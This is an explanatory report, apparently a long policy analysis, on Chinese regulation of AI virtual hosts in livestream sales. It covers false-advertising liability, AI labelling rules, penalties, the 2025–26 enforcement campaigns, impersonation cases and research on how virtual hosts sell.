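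When a model answers viewers live, the company has to review the limits on what the model can say. Huld recommends libraries of approved claims and lists of restricted language, which work for software as well as for people. The snack company could let its model choose among approved answers about ingredients, weight, storage and delivery, and give a fixed reply to any other question. The host would be less lively, but the approved answers would cover most of what biscuit buyers need to know.

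If the company lets the model write freely, testing reduces the risk without removing it. If staff put 1,500 realistic questions to the model and find no wrong answers, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below one in 500 (3 ÷ 1,500). At 300 questions a day, that could still mean up to about four wrong answers a week. The result also holds only for the version they tested and for viewers who ask similar questions.

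Some wrong answers will therefore reach viewers. The company would be wise to correct them on the spot, as Article 31 requires for human marketers. But a spoken correction will reach few of the people who need it, because viewers do not stay long with an ordinary digital host. If the host calls the biscuits peanut-free at 3:00 and corrects itself at 3:10, most viewers who heard the first answer will have left. The company should also message everyone who ordered between the two answers and stop any parcels that have not left the warehouse.

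Operators must keep records of unlawful content and how they dealt with it for at least three years after the livestream ends, Huld notes. A round-the-clock broadcast may run for months, so the company should count from the day it goes off air, not from the day of the mistake. The records may also help the company, because under the Administrative Penalty Law officials do not punish a party that can prove it was not at fault. Test results, blocked topics and prompt corrections would give the company at least some evidence of this.

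### Six lines for the snack company

The invented snack company is considering these lines for its host. The judgements assume that it keeps a clear AI label on screen.

1. "These biscuits are 23 percent peanut, and the full ingredients are on the packet." This is lawful if the figure matches the recipe and the packet. Anyone can check it, and the host does not claim to have done anything.

2. "More than 300 buyers have called these biscuits crisp in their reviews." This is also lawful, provided the reviews are genuine and the company can produce them. It reports other people's experience and identifies whose it is. The company should not pay for the reviews or count one buyer twice.

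3. "They're delicious." This is doubtful, though the risk is small. The host has no sense of taste, but the word describes no event or result and most shoppers treat it as sales talk. "Our bakers think they're delicious" is safer, if the bakers do.

4. "The colleague I'm modelled on eats a bag every afternoon." This is doubtful even if it is true today. Viewers may take it as independent testimony, when she works for the seller. Her consent to the use of her face and voice may not cover stories about her habits. The line would also become false if she stopped eating the biscuits, and a looping script could go on repeating it for months.

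5. "I had a bag for breakfast and wasn't hungry until two." This is unlawful on the reasoning in the Fang Taozi case, because it invents both a use of the product and its effect. In a clip it would be a false advertisement, and in a live broadcast it would be false promotion. Officials might treat it more leniently than a claim about contact lenses, since a biscuit does less harm, but the company has no evidence with which to defend it.

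6. "A handful a day helps your child's immunity." This is unlawful whoever says it. It gives an ordinary food a health function, as the Changping host did. Softer wording, such as "many parents choose nuts for immunity", would not rescue it, because SAMR's campaign also covers benefits that a seller only implies.

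## How violations are found and punished

Chinese authorities act against the misuse of virtual hosts. The CAC runs campaigns through the platforms, which delete content and close accounts. SAMR's local bureaus investigate individual sellers and fine them. The police handle conduct that disturbs public order or is criminal. Shenzhen's market regulator says the CAC is responsible for online content, while market bureaus are responsible for transactions and product quality.

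A seller caught in a CAC campaign usually loses an account. In its September 2026 notice, the CAC masked part of each account's name and said only that platforms had dealt with the accounts under the law and their user agreements. Market bureaus issue formal decisions that state a legal basis and often impose a fine, so their cases reveal more about the law, but the press reports far fewer of them.

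Most published police cases about AI concern rumours. OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026), a summary in an incident database, reports that police in Gansu and Henan issued warnings and administrative penalties to people who had used AI to fake war reports and disaster news. A later entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026), also mentions criminal penalties. Article 67 of the Livestream Measures requires officials to hand over livestream cases that may involve a crime, which could include a seller using a virtual host to commit fraud. 程 describes AI "doctors" whose customers paid for a product to clear blocked blood vessels and received a string of beads.

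### How a case starts

Many leads come from the public. For its 2026 campaign the CAC opened a reporting channel for AI abuses, and its Jiangsu office opened another that took reports of missing labels, according to the CAC's notice of July 2026. The Beijing office combined tips with platforms' own checks, routine patrols and technical screening. Platforms must also report the penalties they impose, so a closed account can lead to an official investigation.

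Regulators can also learn of violations from the companies that generate the content. The law professor Chen Yuefeng told Legal Daily that the Generative AI Measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it and report it to the authorities. If a vendor counts as a provider under those Measures, it would therefore have to report a customer's virtual host that it noticed promising to cure high blood pressure.

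Article 52 of the Livestream Measures lets officials summon a company's managers after a major controversy over its livestream business. The managers must explain themselves and put things right, even if nobody has yet proved a breach. In the Fang Taozi case, viewers raised questions before officials investigated.

### Which office takes the case

Under Article 47, the market or internet regulator where the operator actually does business, at county level or above, handles a case about a livestream room on a platform. The invented snack company would deal with officials in Hangzhou even if its platform were in Beijing. If officials cannot establish where an operator does business, the case goes to the regulator where it is registered. If it has no business registration either, the case goes to the regulator where the platform is based. Platforms, agencies and sellers that broadcast from their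 own websites answer to the regulator at their registered address.

This arrangement puts investigators close to the staff, the computers and the stock. But it can leave a small county office to investigate a seller whose vendor, platform and customers are all in other provinces. The fallback rule may instead burden the cities where the large platforms are based with cases against unregistered sellers from all over the country.

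Article 47 does not mention vendors of virtual hosts. If the vendor's software failed to add hidden labels, the CAC would pursue the vendor under its general rules on enforcement procedure. Hangzhou's market regulator could also pursue the snack company over the same broadcast.

### What evidence officials can use

Under Article 49, officials may inspect premises, copy contracts, invoices and accounts, collect electronic data, and question everyone involved. Platforms must give them sellers' identity details and transaction records. For a virtual host, the most useful documents are probably the vendor contract, the script files and the model's logs, because these show who chose the host's words.

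Some of this evidence may disappear before anyone asks for it. Platforms must keep replays of livestream sales for three years, but a vendor that supplies video without a visible label needs to keep its log of the recipient for only six months. An investigator who opens a case in the seventh month might have the video but no record of who ordered it. The three-year rule doesn't cover separate short videos, which an account can delete.

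Under Article 66, an organisation that obstructs an investigation is fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, unless another law, regulation or rule provides otherwise. The maximum is lower than the highest fines for false promotion, so a seller with damaging accounts might prefer to hide them.

### Penalties under the Livestream Measures

The table lists the penalties most relevant to virtual hosts. Several articles refer to other laws, whose amounts appear here too.

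| Breach | Who pays | First step | Refusal to correct, or a serious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI label; no review before the broadcast (Article 59) | Room operator | Order to correct by a deadline | 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Actual seller's name and address not on screen (Article 58) | Room operator | Order to correct by a deadline | Up to 10,000 yuan, if the operator misses the deadline |
| False claims in a broadcast (Article 62) | Room operator, marketer or agency | Order to stop, and a fine of up to 1 million yuan under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law | 1–2 million yuan |
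| False advertisement (Article 62) | Advertiser, agent or publisher | Usually three to five times the advertising fee under the Advertising Law | Higher multiples |
| No effective measures against AI deception (Article 54) | Platform | Order to correct by a deadline | 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| No action against a seller who harms consumers (Article 56) | Platform | Order to correct, and possibly 50,000–500,000 yuan under the E-Commerce Law | 500,000–2 million yuan |
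| Breaches within the CAC's field, including missing labels (Article 65) | Any of them | Order to correct by a deadline | 10,000–100,000 yuan, and possibly suspension of the service |

A room operator that forgets the AI label normally pays no fine if it adds the label when told to. The fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about US$14,000) applies only if the operator refuses to comply or the case is serious. The Measures do not define "serious", so a bureau must judge this from facts such as how long the label was missing and whether the company removed it deliberately. Giving operators a chance to correct the violation first suits an honest company whose layout broke during an update, but it also lets a dishonest one leave the label off until somebody complains.

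The law treats false claims much more seriously than missing labels and allows no grace period for them. If the snack company's host told viewers that nuts improve children's immunity, the bureau could fine the company at once, whether or not an AI label was on screen.

The market bureaus can punish a missing label under Article 59, and the CAC can do so under Article 65. The Administrative Penalty Law forbids two fines for the same act and applies the rule with the higher fine. The two articles set the same range of fines, so the main difference is that the CAC can also suspend the service. Article 59 refers only to the "labelling duty" in Article 37, whereas Article 65 covers all of Article 37. An operator that showed a label at the start and then stopped reminding viewers could therefore dispute whether Article 59 applies, but would have less room to dispute Article 65.

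Under Articles 54, 59 and 65, if another law or administrative regulation already penalises the conduct, that law or regulation applies instead. A platform that ignored AI deception could therefore pay far more than 100,000 yuan if the same failure also violated the E-Commerce Law.

Penalties can also harm a business beyond the money it loses. Under Article 51, SAMR publishes penalties in the national company credit system, where suppliers and banks can find them, and the CAC keeps a list of seriously dishonest internet businesses. Shenzhen's market regulator lists credit sanctions among its new tools, along with summoning managers and cutting off a seller's traffic. It may also reduce or waive the penalty for an agency that can prove it reviewed and managed its marketers reasonably.

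### Penalties under the AI rules

The rules on deep synthesis and labelling set no fines of their own. The Deep Synthesis Provisions are based on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's regulation on internet information services. Under Article 22 of the Provisions, officials penalise violations under such laws and refer breaches of public order to the police.

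The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) (the Labelling Measures) have even less force. They are numbered as an official communication, not a ministerial order, so they cannot create penalties. Article 13 leaves each department to apply the laws it already enforces.

The penalties are clearer for livestreams than for short videos. If the snack company broadcasts without a label, Article 59 of the Livestream Measures sets out the consequences. If it posts an unlabelled clip that makes no false claim, it breaks Article 10 of the Labelling Measures, but it is hard to identify a law that sets a fine for this. The platform can still reduce the clip's reach or suspend the account.

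The Cybersecurity Law contains the heaviest fines for platforms that let illegal content spread. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) for platforms that fail to stop prohibited information, and the new maximum applies when the consequences are especially serious. In an ordinary case, the platform receives a warning and may be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, the fine can reach 2 million yuan. A truthful snack broadcast that lacks a label probably does not count as prohibited information. A platform is more likely to face these fines if it leaves thousands of fake doctors online after the CAC has told it to remove them.

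Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that seriously misuses personal data, including faces and voices, can face a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its previous year's turnover. A vendor that cloned people at scale without consent would risk a heavier penalty under this law than under any rule on AI.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC has run a Qinglang campaign against AI abuse in each of the last two years. The 2025 campaign began in April and had two phases. By 20 June, officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The CAC's Shanghai office penalised three AI applications that had skipped the required assessment and filing, and its Zhejiang office had app stores remove a face-swapping app that had not had a security assessment, according to The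 Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

The CAC announced the 2026 campaign on 30 April. According to gov.cn, its targets included unfiled models, unsafe training data, disinformation, harm to minors and "digital swill", meaning muddled, low-grade AI content. The first phase focused on AI companies and their products, including those that did not label their output. The second focused on misuse of AI, such as spreading false information, impersonating others and running networks of fake accounts.

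| Announced | Action | Items removed | Accounts punished | Products and sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | 2025 campaign, first phase | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 AI products |
| 12 February 2026 | False content without AI labels | 543,000 | 13,421 | Not announced |
| 6 July 2026 | 2026 campaign, first phase | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 AI products |
| 2 September 2026 | 2026 campaign, second phase | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 sites and apps |
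| 6 November 2026 | Impersonation of public figures | 47,000 | 3,961 | Not announced |

Very little of this concerns virtual hosts. The September notice groups its examples under seven headings, from vulgar remakes of classic novels to obscene chatbots. One clause, under the heading for false information, covers digital humans that sold goods through false promotion and misled older people. The CAC did not announce how many of the 49,000 accounts used digital humans in this way.

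Local figures are also hard to reconcile with the national ones. Platforms in Shanghai removed 1.74 million posts and penalised 4,200 accounts between late June and late July, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). That is nearly a third of the posts but only about 9 percent of the accounts in the national total announced five weeks later. Offenders in Shanghai may have posted far more each, or platforms there may have deleted posts more readily than they penalised accounts.

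Platforms removed 241,000 short videos and corrected or added tags 1.275 million times in two months, according to a CAC notice of 10 July 2026. These figures do not belong in the table because the CAC was enforcing its rules on tagging short videos. The offenders it named had staged scenes, such as a single father delivering takeaways with his child, and presented them as real. Counting these corrections as AI labelling would greatly overstate how often officials enforce the AI labelling rules.

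### Cases about missing labels

In November 2025, less than three months after the Labelling Measures took effect, the authorities acted against a batch of mobile apps that did not label AI content properly. They summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

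The action of February 2026 was much larger and aimed at people who posted content. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory. It covered Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat. Most of the content had other problems besides a missing label. TechNode (2026) lists fabricated stories, impersonations of public figures and invented incidents. The title of the CAC's notice, listed in the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI bulletin, refers to false information spread without AI labels. The action against the 13,421 accounts is therefore weak evidence of how officials would treat an honest advertisement whose maker forgot the label.

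A day after the notice, Xiaohongshu announced that it would limit the reach of AI content that creators had not labelled (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Users had been complaining about realistic fake videos of public figures made with Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, Douyin's owner. A merchant on Xiaohongshu could now lose viewers over a missing label, even if no official had found a breach.

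On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut); Maoxiang, where users create and talk to virtual characters; and Jimeng, a platform for generating content (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The CAC summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible. Reuters reported that the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law but gave no details of the penalties, so it is unclear whether they included fines.

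Action against a tool can do more than action against its users, because if Jianying writes the correct label into every export, its users' clips are labelled without any effort. App stores can have a similar effect. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei's store began checking generative AI services specifically for their filing and labelling.

There appears to be no published case in which a market bureau fined a room operator under Article 59 solely for not labeling its virtual host. The Changping company was fined over a health claim. The lack of such cases may mean that operators add the label when told to, in which case the article is working as designed, or that inspectors seldom check for it.

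### Impersonation cases

Sellers who use a famous person's likeness have attracted more attention. In June 2025 the market bureau in Beijing's Haidian district acted against a company that had used AI to edit videos of a well-known state television presenter and added its own script, Legal Daily reports. The videos advertised an ordinary food, "deep-sea polyene fish oil", as a remedy for dizziness, headaches and numb hands and feet. The company was easy to identify because it had posted the videos on its own account. The bureau punished it under the Advertising Law, but Legal Daily does not give the amount of the penalty.

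The bureau in Gao County, Sichuan, caught a much smaller operator, a man surnamed Yuan who had registered a Douyin account with his mother's personal details. Between 30 June and 18 August 2025 he reposted three sales videos for farm eggs and bamboo chopsticks that featured an AI imitation of an Olympic champion, and earned commission from the merchant. Douyin closed the account and the bureau fined him 3,000 yuan (about US$440), according to 薛 and 陈 (2026), in *主播编造“助农推荐官”身份营销，被市监罚款逾1万*.

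Sichuan's regulator published Yuan's case with five others, and his fine was modest by comparison. A human livestreamer had to pay about 10,400 yuan for posing as an official promoter of local farm produce to sell mandarins. A restaurant had to pay 100,000 yuan for copying another restaurant's signs and menus. Yuan's lighter penalty may reflect his small role, since he only reposted the videos.

Officials in Quanzhou, Fujian, imposed the largest fine in these impersonation cases. They fined a company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains over AI imitations of the businessman Yu Donglai, according to the OECD's summary of press reports from September 2025. Douyin closed more than 1,000 accounts over the same wave of imitations. On those figures, one company was fined and the others lost only their accounts, although later penalties may have gone unreported.

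The CAC has pursued the same conduct through the platforms. An earlier drive against deepfake livestream sales removed more than 8,700 items and dealt with over 11,000 accounts, according to Digital Watch's *China targets deepfake livestreams of public figures*. On 6 November 2026 the CAC announced another drive. Accounts on WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had sold goods with imitations of celebrities' faces and voices, and some had used photographs of celebrities' relatives or altered versions of their image. Checking faces against a library of celebrities would not necessarily detect the use of relatives' photographs.

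### What a breach earns and what it costs

Fang Taozi's operator lost money because its fine equalled a fee it never received. An operator that collects its fees and expects to escape punishment most of the time could still expect to profit.

Let *G* be the fee for a false advertisement, *p* the chance that officials catch it, and *k* the fine as a multiple of the fee. An operator who is caught loses the fee and pays the fine. Generating the video costs almost nothing, so the average profit is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pkG*, which is zero when *p* = 1/(1 + *k*).

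| Fine | Chance of being caught at which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|
| Equal to the fee | 50% |
| Three times the fee | 25% |
| Five times the fee | 17% |

If the fine equals the advertising fee, officials would have to catch half of false advertisements to make them unprofitable. If the fine is five times the fee, they would have to catch one in six. This calculation excludes damage to a brand, which can be large. Fang Taozi's operator suspended the character's commercial work, which may have cost the operator more than the fine.

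Small fines deter even less because AI videos are so cheap to make. 程 found that a 15-second AI video of a restaurant visit cost less than 10 yuan, against about 1,500 yuan for a human presenter's visit. A merchant that replaced four human visits with generated ones would save nearly 6,000 yuan, more than the 5,000-yuan fine in the Changping case. One tool for making digital humans cost about 250 yuan a year, roughly a twentieth of that fine.

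Wang Jun, the Beijing lawyer who criticised the labelling rules, told Legal Daily that fines are low because they depend on the advertising fee, which officials often cannot establish. This is only part of the explanation, because Article 55 of the Advertising Law sets a fine of 200,000 to 1 million yuan when officials cannot calculate the fee or it is clearly too low. On paper, a seller with no records should be fined more than one with a small, well-documented fee. Yuan's 3,000 yuan fine, for example, could be three times a commission of 1,000 yuan, though the bureau did not publish its calculation.

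The very small fines also seem to come from officials' discretion. The Administrative Penalty Law requires them to reduce a penalty if the offender has removed the harm, and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law sets no minimum for false promotion. A bureau may have good reason to be lenient with a small shop that took down a claim at once, but other sellers see only the amount of the fine.

For an established merchant, losing airtime usually matters more than the fine for a missing label. JD.com's digital hosts brought in an average of about 130 yuan an hour. At that rate, a week's suspension would cost the snack company roughly 22,000 yuan in sales, or about 4,400 yuan in profit if its margin is 20%. It would pay no fine if it corrected the label. A well-known brand with a busier livestream would lose far more, so the platform's penalty grows with the seller's sales, while the fine stays within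 a fixed range of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

### Abandoned accounts

This deterrent fails when the account has no value to its operator. 程 reports that accounts posting false content in bulk are often small and newly registered, under identities from other places or with a sole trader's papers. When complaints arrive or the platform cuts the account's traffic, the operator abandons it and starts again under another name. By the time officials trace the account, they often cannot find the person who controlled it.

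Yuan's account used his mother's real details, so an ordinary identity check would have found nothing wrong. The bureau still traced him, perhaps because she was family. Tracing him would have been harder if he had bought a stranger's details from another province.

Virtual hosts make it easier for banned sellers to return. A human seller who comes back under a borrowed name risks being recognized on camera, but the operator of a virtual host can change its face along with the account, leaving only the registration details to check against the blacklist.

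Payments are harder to disguise than a host's face, because somebody has to receive the proceeds. 程 describes proposals to trace a sale from the people who made the digital human and wrote the script to those who bought the traffic and profited. The Livestream Measures already give officials access to contracts and accounts, so they could follow the payments in a serious case. But this takes time and cooperation between provinces, which is hard to justify for a fine of 3,000 yuan.

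### Closed channels

Officials also miss some advertisements because they never see them. In August 2026 a consumer found two health-food shops advertising in WeChat Moments, a feed of posts from a user's contacts, with videos in the style of the state broadcaster's evening news. The videos had nearly identical "newsreaders", and one included an interview with a researcher from an obesity institute that does not exist. A check confirmed that both videos were made with AI, Legal Daily reports.

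Wang explains that sellers use recommendation algorithms to send such videos to older people's feeds and private groups, where regulators cannot watch everything and have trouble preserving evidence. A younger inspector could browse the same app for a week without seeing one. She could set up a test account with an older person's viewing habits, but she would still need a member of a private group to report the videos shared there.

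Wang proposes that platforms check a health food's advertising approval number before allowing a product link, and that they restrict the targeting of health advertisements at older users. The approval check would not require anyone to watch the video, since a seller without approval could not attach the product. It would do little about the Haidian and Changping cases, where sellers made illegal claims about ordinary foods, which need no approval.

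An industry insider told 程 that platforms often update their detection models only after a published penalty makes clear what officials will punish, because a blanket filter on phrases such as "I tested it myself" would also block honest creators. A well-explained decision against one seller can therefore affect many others, whereas platform reviewers cannot derive a rule from an enforcement campaign's totals.

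### What the totals leave out

The campaign figures show how much illegal content platforms removed, but not what share they caught. The CAC announced that platforms deleted 5.61 million illegal AI items during the second phase of 2026. That would be half of the total if platforms carried 11.2 million such items, but one in 20 if they carried 112 million.

Platforms removed about six times as many items in the first phase of 2026 as in the first phase of 2025, but the reason is unclear. There may have been more abuse, or officials may have worked harder or counted more kinds of content as abuse. The two phases also had different targets and lengths, though each lasted roughly two months.

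The announcements also don't define an "item". Dividing items by accounts gives about 260 per account in the first phase of 2025, 40 in the February action on missing labels, 114 in the second phase of 2026 and 12 in the November action on impersonation. The earlier drive against deepfake livestreams gives fewer than one. Some accounts presumably lost their posts without being closed, and others were closed before anyone counted their posts, so the sum of the figures would have no clear meaning.

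A random sample would be more informative. If inspectors picked 2,000 sales rooms that used virtual hosts and found 100 without a proper label, they could estimate the failure rate at 5 percent, give or take about one point. Repeating the survey every six months would show whether the rate was falling. Finding undeclared hosts would be the hard part, but platforms could supply a list of declared ones, and inspectors could ask the operators of rooms that never go off air who is presenting.

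## Evidence on whether the rules work

The number of deleted posts and closed accounts measures the work of officials and platforms, but not whether shoppers are better off. The rules would be working if viewers knew when a host was synthetic, sellers made fewer false claims, companies stopped copying people's faces and voices without consent, and honest merchants could still use virtual hosts cheaply. Researchers have good evidence on how well virtual hosts sell and some on AI labels outside livestreaming, but very little on what viewers of Chinese sales livestreams notice or believe.

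### How many rooms carry a label

Nobody appears to have published the share of virtual-host rooms that display a proper label. Journalists have looked at labelling, but without drawing a sample. Legal Daily found a few AI newsreader videos that sellers had not labelled, and 程 found that labelling was uneven in AI clips recommending restaurants. In September 2026, *AI医生形象带货卖药 责任谁来担* (2026), an investigation by the state broadcaster CCTV, found many AI "medical workers" promoting remedies for eye disease and grey hair. Some digital-human advertisements had no AI label, and some apps for making them offered to remove the watermark.

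These were mostly recorded clips, and the reporters were looking for abuse, so their findings show that unlabelled hosts exist but not how common they are in live rooms.

Any survey would first have to decide what counts as a proper label, because official advice conflicts with the Labelling Standard. In August 2026 Beijing's market regulator told shoppers to look beside the host, or at the start and end of the video, for wording such as "AI数字人主播" (AI digital-human host), according to 央视新闻's *AI虚拟主播难辨真假？* (2026). The Standard requires "生成" (generated) or "合成" (synthesised). The regulator's example contains neither, so a merchant who copied it would break the Standard. A survey should give separate figures for rooms with any notice, rooms with the correct wording, and rooms where the notice is also large enough and stays on screen.

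Provincial regulators could collect these figures. Fujian's market regulator reported in *关于省十四届人大四次会议第1731号建议的协办意见* (2026), an opinion sent to the provincial cyberspace office on a legislator's proposal, that its monitoring system had covered 28,472 livestream sessions. Its bureaus had handled 426 livestream cases of all kinds since 2025. If inspectors also recorded whether the host was synthetic and what the label said, the province would have its first failure rate.

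### Whether viewers notice

No published study appears to have tested whether Chinese shoppers notice an AI label in a livestream sales room. British research on a similar problem gives some reason to doubt that they do. The research, commissioned by the UK's advertising regulator, found that many consumers had trouble recognising influencers' paid posts, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Social media feeds have no advertising breaks, and influencers mix paid posts with ordinary recommendations. A sales room is more obviously commercial, but its AI label competes for attention with prices, comments and product cards.

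A Chinese version would be simple to run. Researchers could show volunteers a 40-second extract from a sales room, about as long as viewers stay with an ordinary digital host. Some would see a label of the legal size, some a smaller one and some none, and all would then say who they thought was presenting. If half the volunteers without a label recognised the host as synthetic, the researchers would need roughly 390 people per group to reliably detect a rise to 60 percent. They should recruit older shoppers as a separate sample, because many deceptive videos target them.

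Without a label, shoppers have few other ways to tell that a host is AI-generated. Shanghai prosecutors advise viewers to ask the host an unrelated question, watch for two or three minutes for repeated gestures, and check whether the lips match the sound, according to 千龙网's *你在直播间里看到的带货场面，可能是AI合成的* (2026). But a host with a language model can answer the unrelated question, and few viewers stay long enough to see a gesture repeat.

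### What a label does to trust and purchases

Most research on AI labels concerns news and social media images, and comes from outside China. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, AI labels reduced belief in misleading posts but barely changed people's intention to engage with them. In another, labels made people more doubtful of false claims illustrated with generated images, as intended, but also more doubtful of true claims with labelled images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels lowered perceived accuracy, and that their other effects were limited. On TikTok, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts.

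The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes earlier research in which people correctly linked "AI Generated" with AI-made content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. This supports the Standard's choice of "AI生成", which identifies the technology without implying that the seller is being deceptive.

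Disclosure may affect buying more than clicking. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which a financial services company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchase rates by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

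The loss in a sales room is probably much smaller, because viewers can see the product and the price. The effect in the study was also weaker among customers with more experience of AI, and Chinese shoppers in 2026 have plenty. But even a small fraction of the loss in the study would give merchants a reason to hide the label.

Only a platform could measure the effect of labels on sales. If 2 percent of viewers normally buy, researchers would need about 73,000 viewers in each group to detect a fall to 1.8 percent. Article 37 of the Livestream Measures requires a label, so they also could not lawfully include a live room without one. They could compare a label of the minimum size with a larger one on air, and test the unlabelled version on volunteers in a simulated shop.

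### How virtual hosts sell

The best evidence on sales comes from Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace. *AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined a before-and-after comparison with a randomised field experiment. The comparison covered 328 products from a fashion retailer that had started using digital hosts. Digital hosts promoted 72 products, human hosts promoted 74, and 182 had no host. Human hosts raised sales significantly, while digital hosts did only slightly better than no host, according to *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025), published by UBC, a co-author's university.

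In an online grocery shop, the researchers began with a basic cartoon-like host and added features one at a time. Letting the host answer questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25 percent and revenue by 86 percent, so the average item sold brought in about 49 percent more. A prize draw raised the number sold by 17 percent and revenue by 70 percent. More humanlike voices and faces helped less. Only the hosts with improved live answers sold as well as human hosts.

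Live interaction is both the most profitable feature for merchants and the hardest to review, and Douyin's 2023 rule restricts it by requiring a human to drive it. Yanwen Wang, one of the researchers, suggests letting one person monitor several AI hosts and step in when a question needs it.

The result may be out of date. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, the journal version, has a manuscript number from 2023, so at least some of the hosts studied probably predate today's language models.

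Laboratory studies suggest that viewers' response to an AI host also depends on the product. *电商主播类型对消费者购买行为的影响*, by 王, 徐 and colleagues, reports one behavioural experiment and two eye-tracking experiments comparing "search" goods, which buyers can judge from a description, with "experience" goods, which they have to try. Participants felt more empathy with an AI host, and were more willing to buy from it, when it sold search goods. Human hosts did equally well with both. *Can virtual streamers replace human streamers?* (Yan, Tang and Liu, 2024) also compared virtual and human hosts across product types.

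Some press reports are more positive about virtual hosts. 404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* describes a virtual host selling Brother printers on Taobao at all hours, even when nobody is watching. A printer is close to a pure search good, so the host's success would fit the laboratory results.

The June 2025 broadcast by Luo Yonghao's digital copy drew more than 13 million views in just over six hours. It brought in more orders for electronics and food than Luo's own debut on the same platform a month earlier, according to Asia News Network's *In China, digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* (2025). This comparison covers only one celebrity, and the broadcasts differed in more than the host. The Tmall study is a better guide for an ordinary merchant. The invented snack company's products fall between the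 two types, since a host can describe a biscuit's weight and ingredients but not its taste.

Commercial pressure may push developers towards the claims that regulators punish. *Ottilie* (2026) presents a virtual host built for the Chinese beauty trade, mainly to increase sales. The paper's example of good selling is a skilled host who answers a hesitant viewer by drawing on personal experience. A virtual host that copied this literally would invent the experience, as Fang Taozi did with contact lenses. Developers who train a host only to increase sales may therefore have to add a rule against inventing experiences.

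### False claims and copied faces

No series of figures shows whether virtual hosts now make fewer false claims. During the June 2026 shopping festival, the China Consumers Association found 1,917,839 negative consumer comments, of which 320,478 (16.7 percent) concerned improper marketing, 程 reports. The association named AI fakery and invented scenes as a new problem, but the improper marketing category covers far more than AI. Negative comments also rise with sales, so a useful series would count them per million orders.

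In March 2026, 人民日报 (2026) interviewed a Beijing office worker who thought hosts had become more careful than a few years earlier, and a retired teacher who had spent three months drinking an ordinary beverage that a host had sold her as a treatment for high blood pressure. Neither was talking about virtual hosts. Two months later, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Experts and Scenes Used in Chinese Livestream E-Commerce Deceive Consumers* (2026) recorded AI-made experts, false "medical grade" claims and fabricated production scenes.

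Replays would give better evidence. Platforms must keep them for three years, so a regulator could take a random sample each quarter and have reviewers check every claim without knowing which hosts had drawn complaints. Comparing virtual with human hosts would help separate the effect of the AI rules from changes across the whole trade. But the three-year rule took effect only in February 2026, and many earlier broadcasts may no longer exist. Without them, the study would have no reliable baseline.

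A fraud in Shanghai is evidence of how well the rules work against people who never intended to follow them. From December 2025 to January 2026, three people combined clips of a real broadcast with an AI script and played the result in a loop, 千龙网 reports. They offered an electric stove worth about 2,000 yuan for just over 200. Buyers had to join a chat group and pay through a separate mini-program, so the livestream platform did not see the sales. The sellers sent a gas stove worth 29.5 yuan for about a fifth of the orders and nothing for the rest.

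When the platform closed an account, the group opened another. They put a real person on camera until the platform trusted the account, then switched back to the recording. A business that worked with the sales room eventually noticed a run of identical complaints and called the police. Nearly 50 confirmed victims, mostly in their sixties, had lost just over 10,000 yuan in total. In July 2026 the court sentenced the leader to 11 months in prison and gave the others suspended sentences.

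Sellers also still copy famous faces. On 18 October 2026 the actress Wu Yue protested on Weibo about an AI video that used her likeness to recommend a product, according to 封面新闻's *AI伪造吴越“带货”，危害性不止侵犯肖像权* (2026). She told the account to return the money it had taken from buyers. By then the Labelling Measures had been in force for more than a year, and the Supreme People's Court had issued its Opinion on AI clones six weeks earlier.

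One case cannot show whether copying is becoming rarer. Platforms could measure the trend, though only for famous people, by running face-matching software on a random sample of sales videos every month to look for, say, 500 public figures. They would have to keep the software and the list of figures unchanged, since better detection would look like more abuse.

### What lawful use costs

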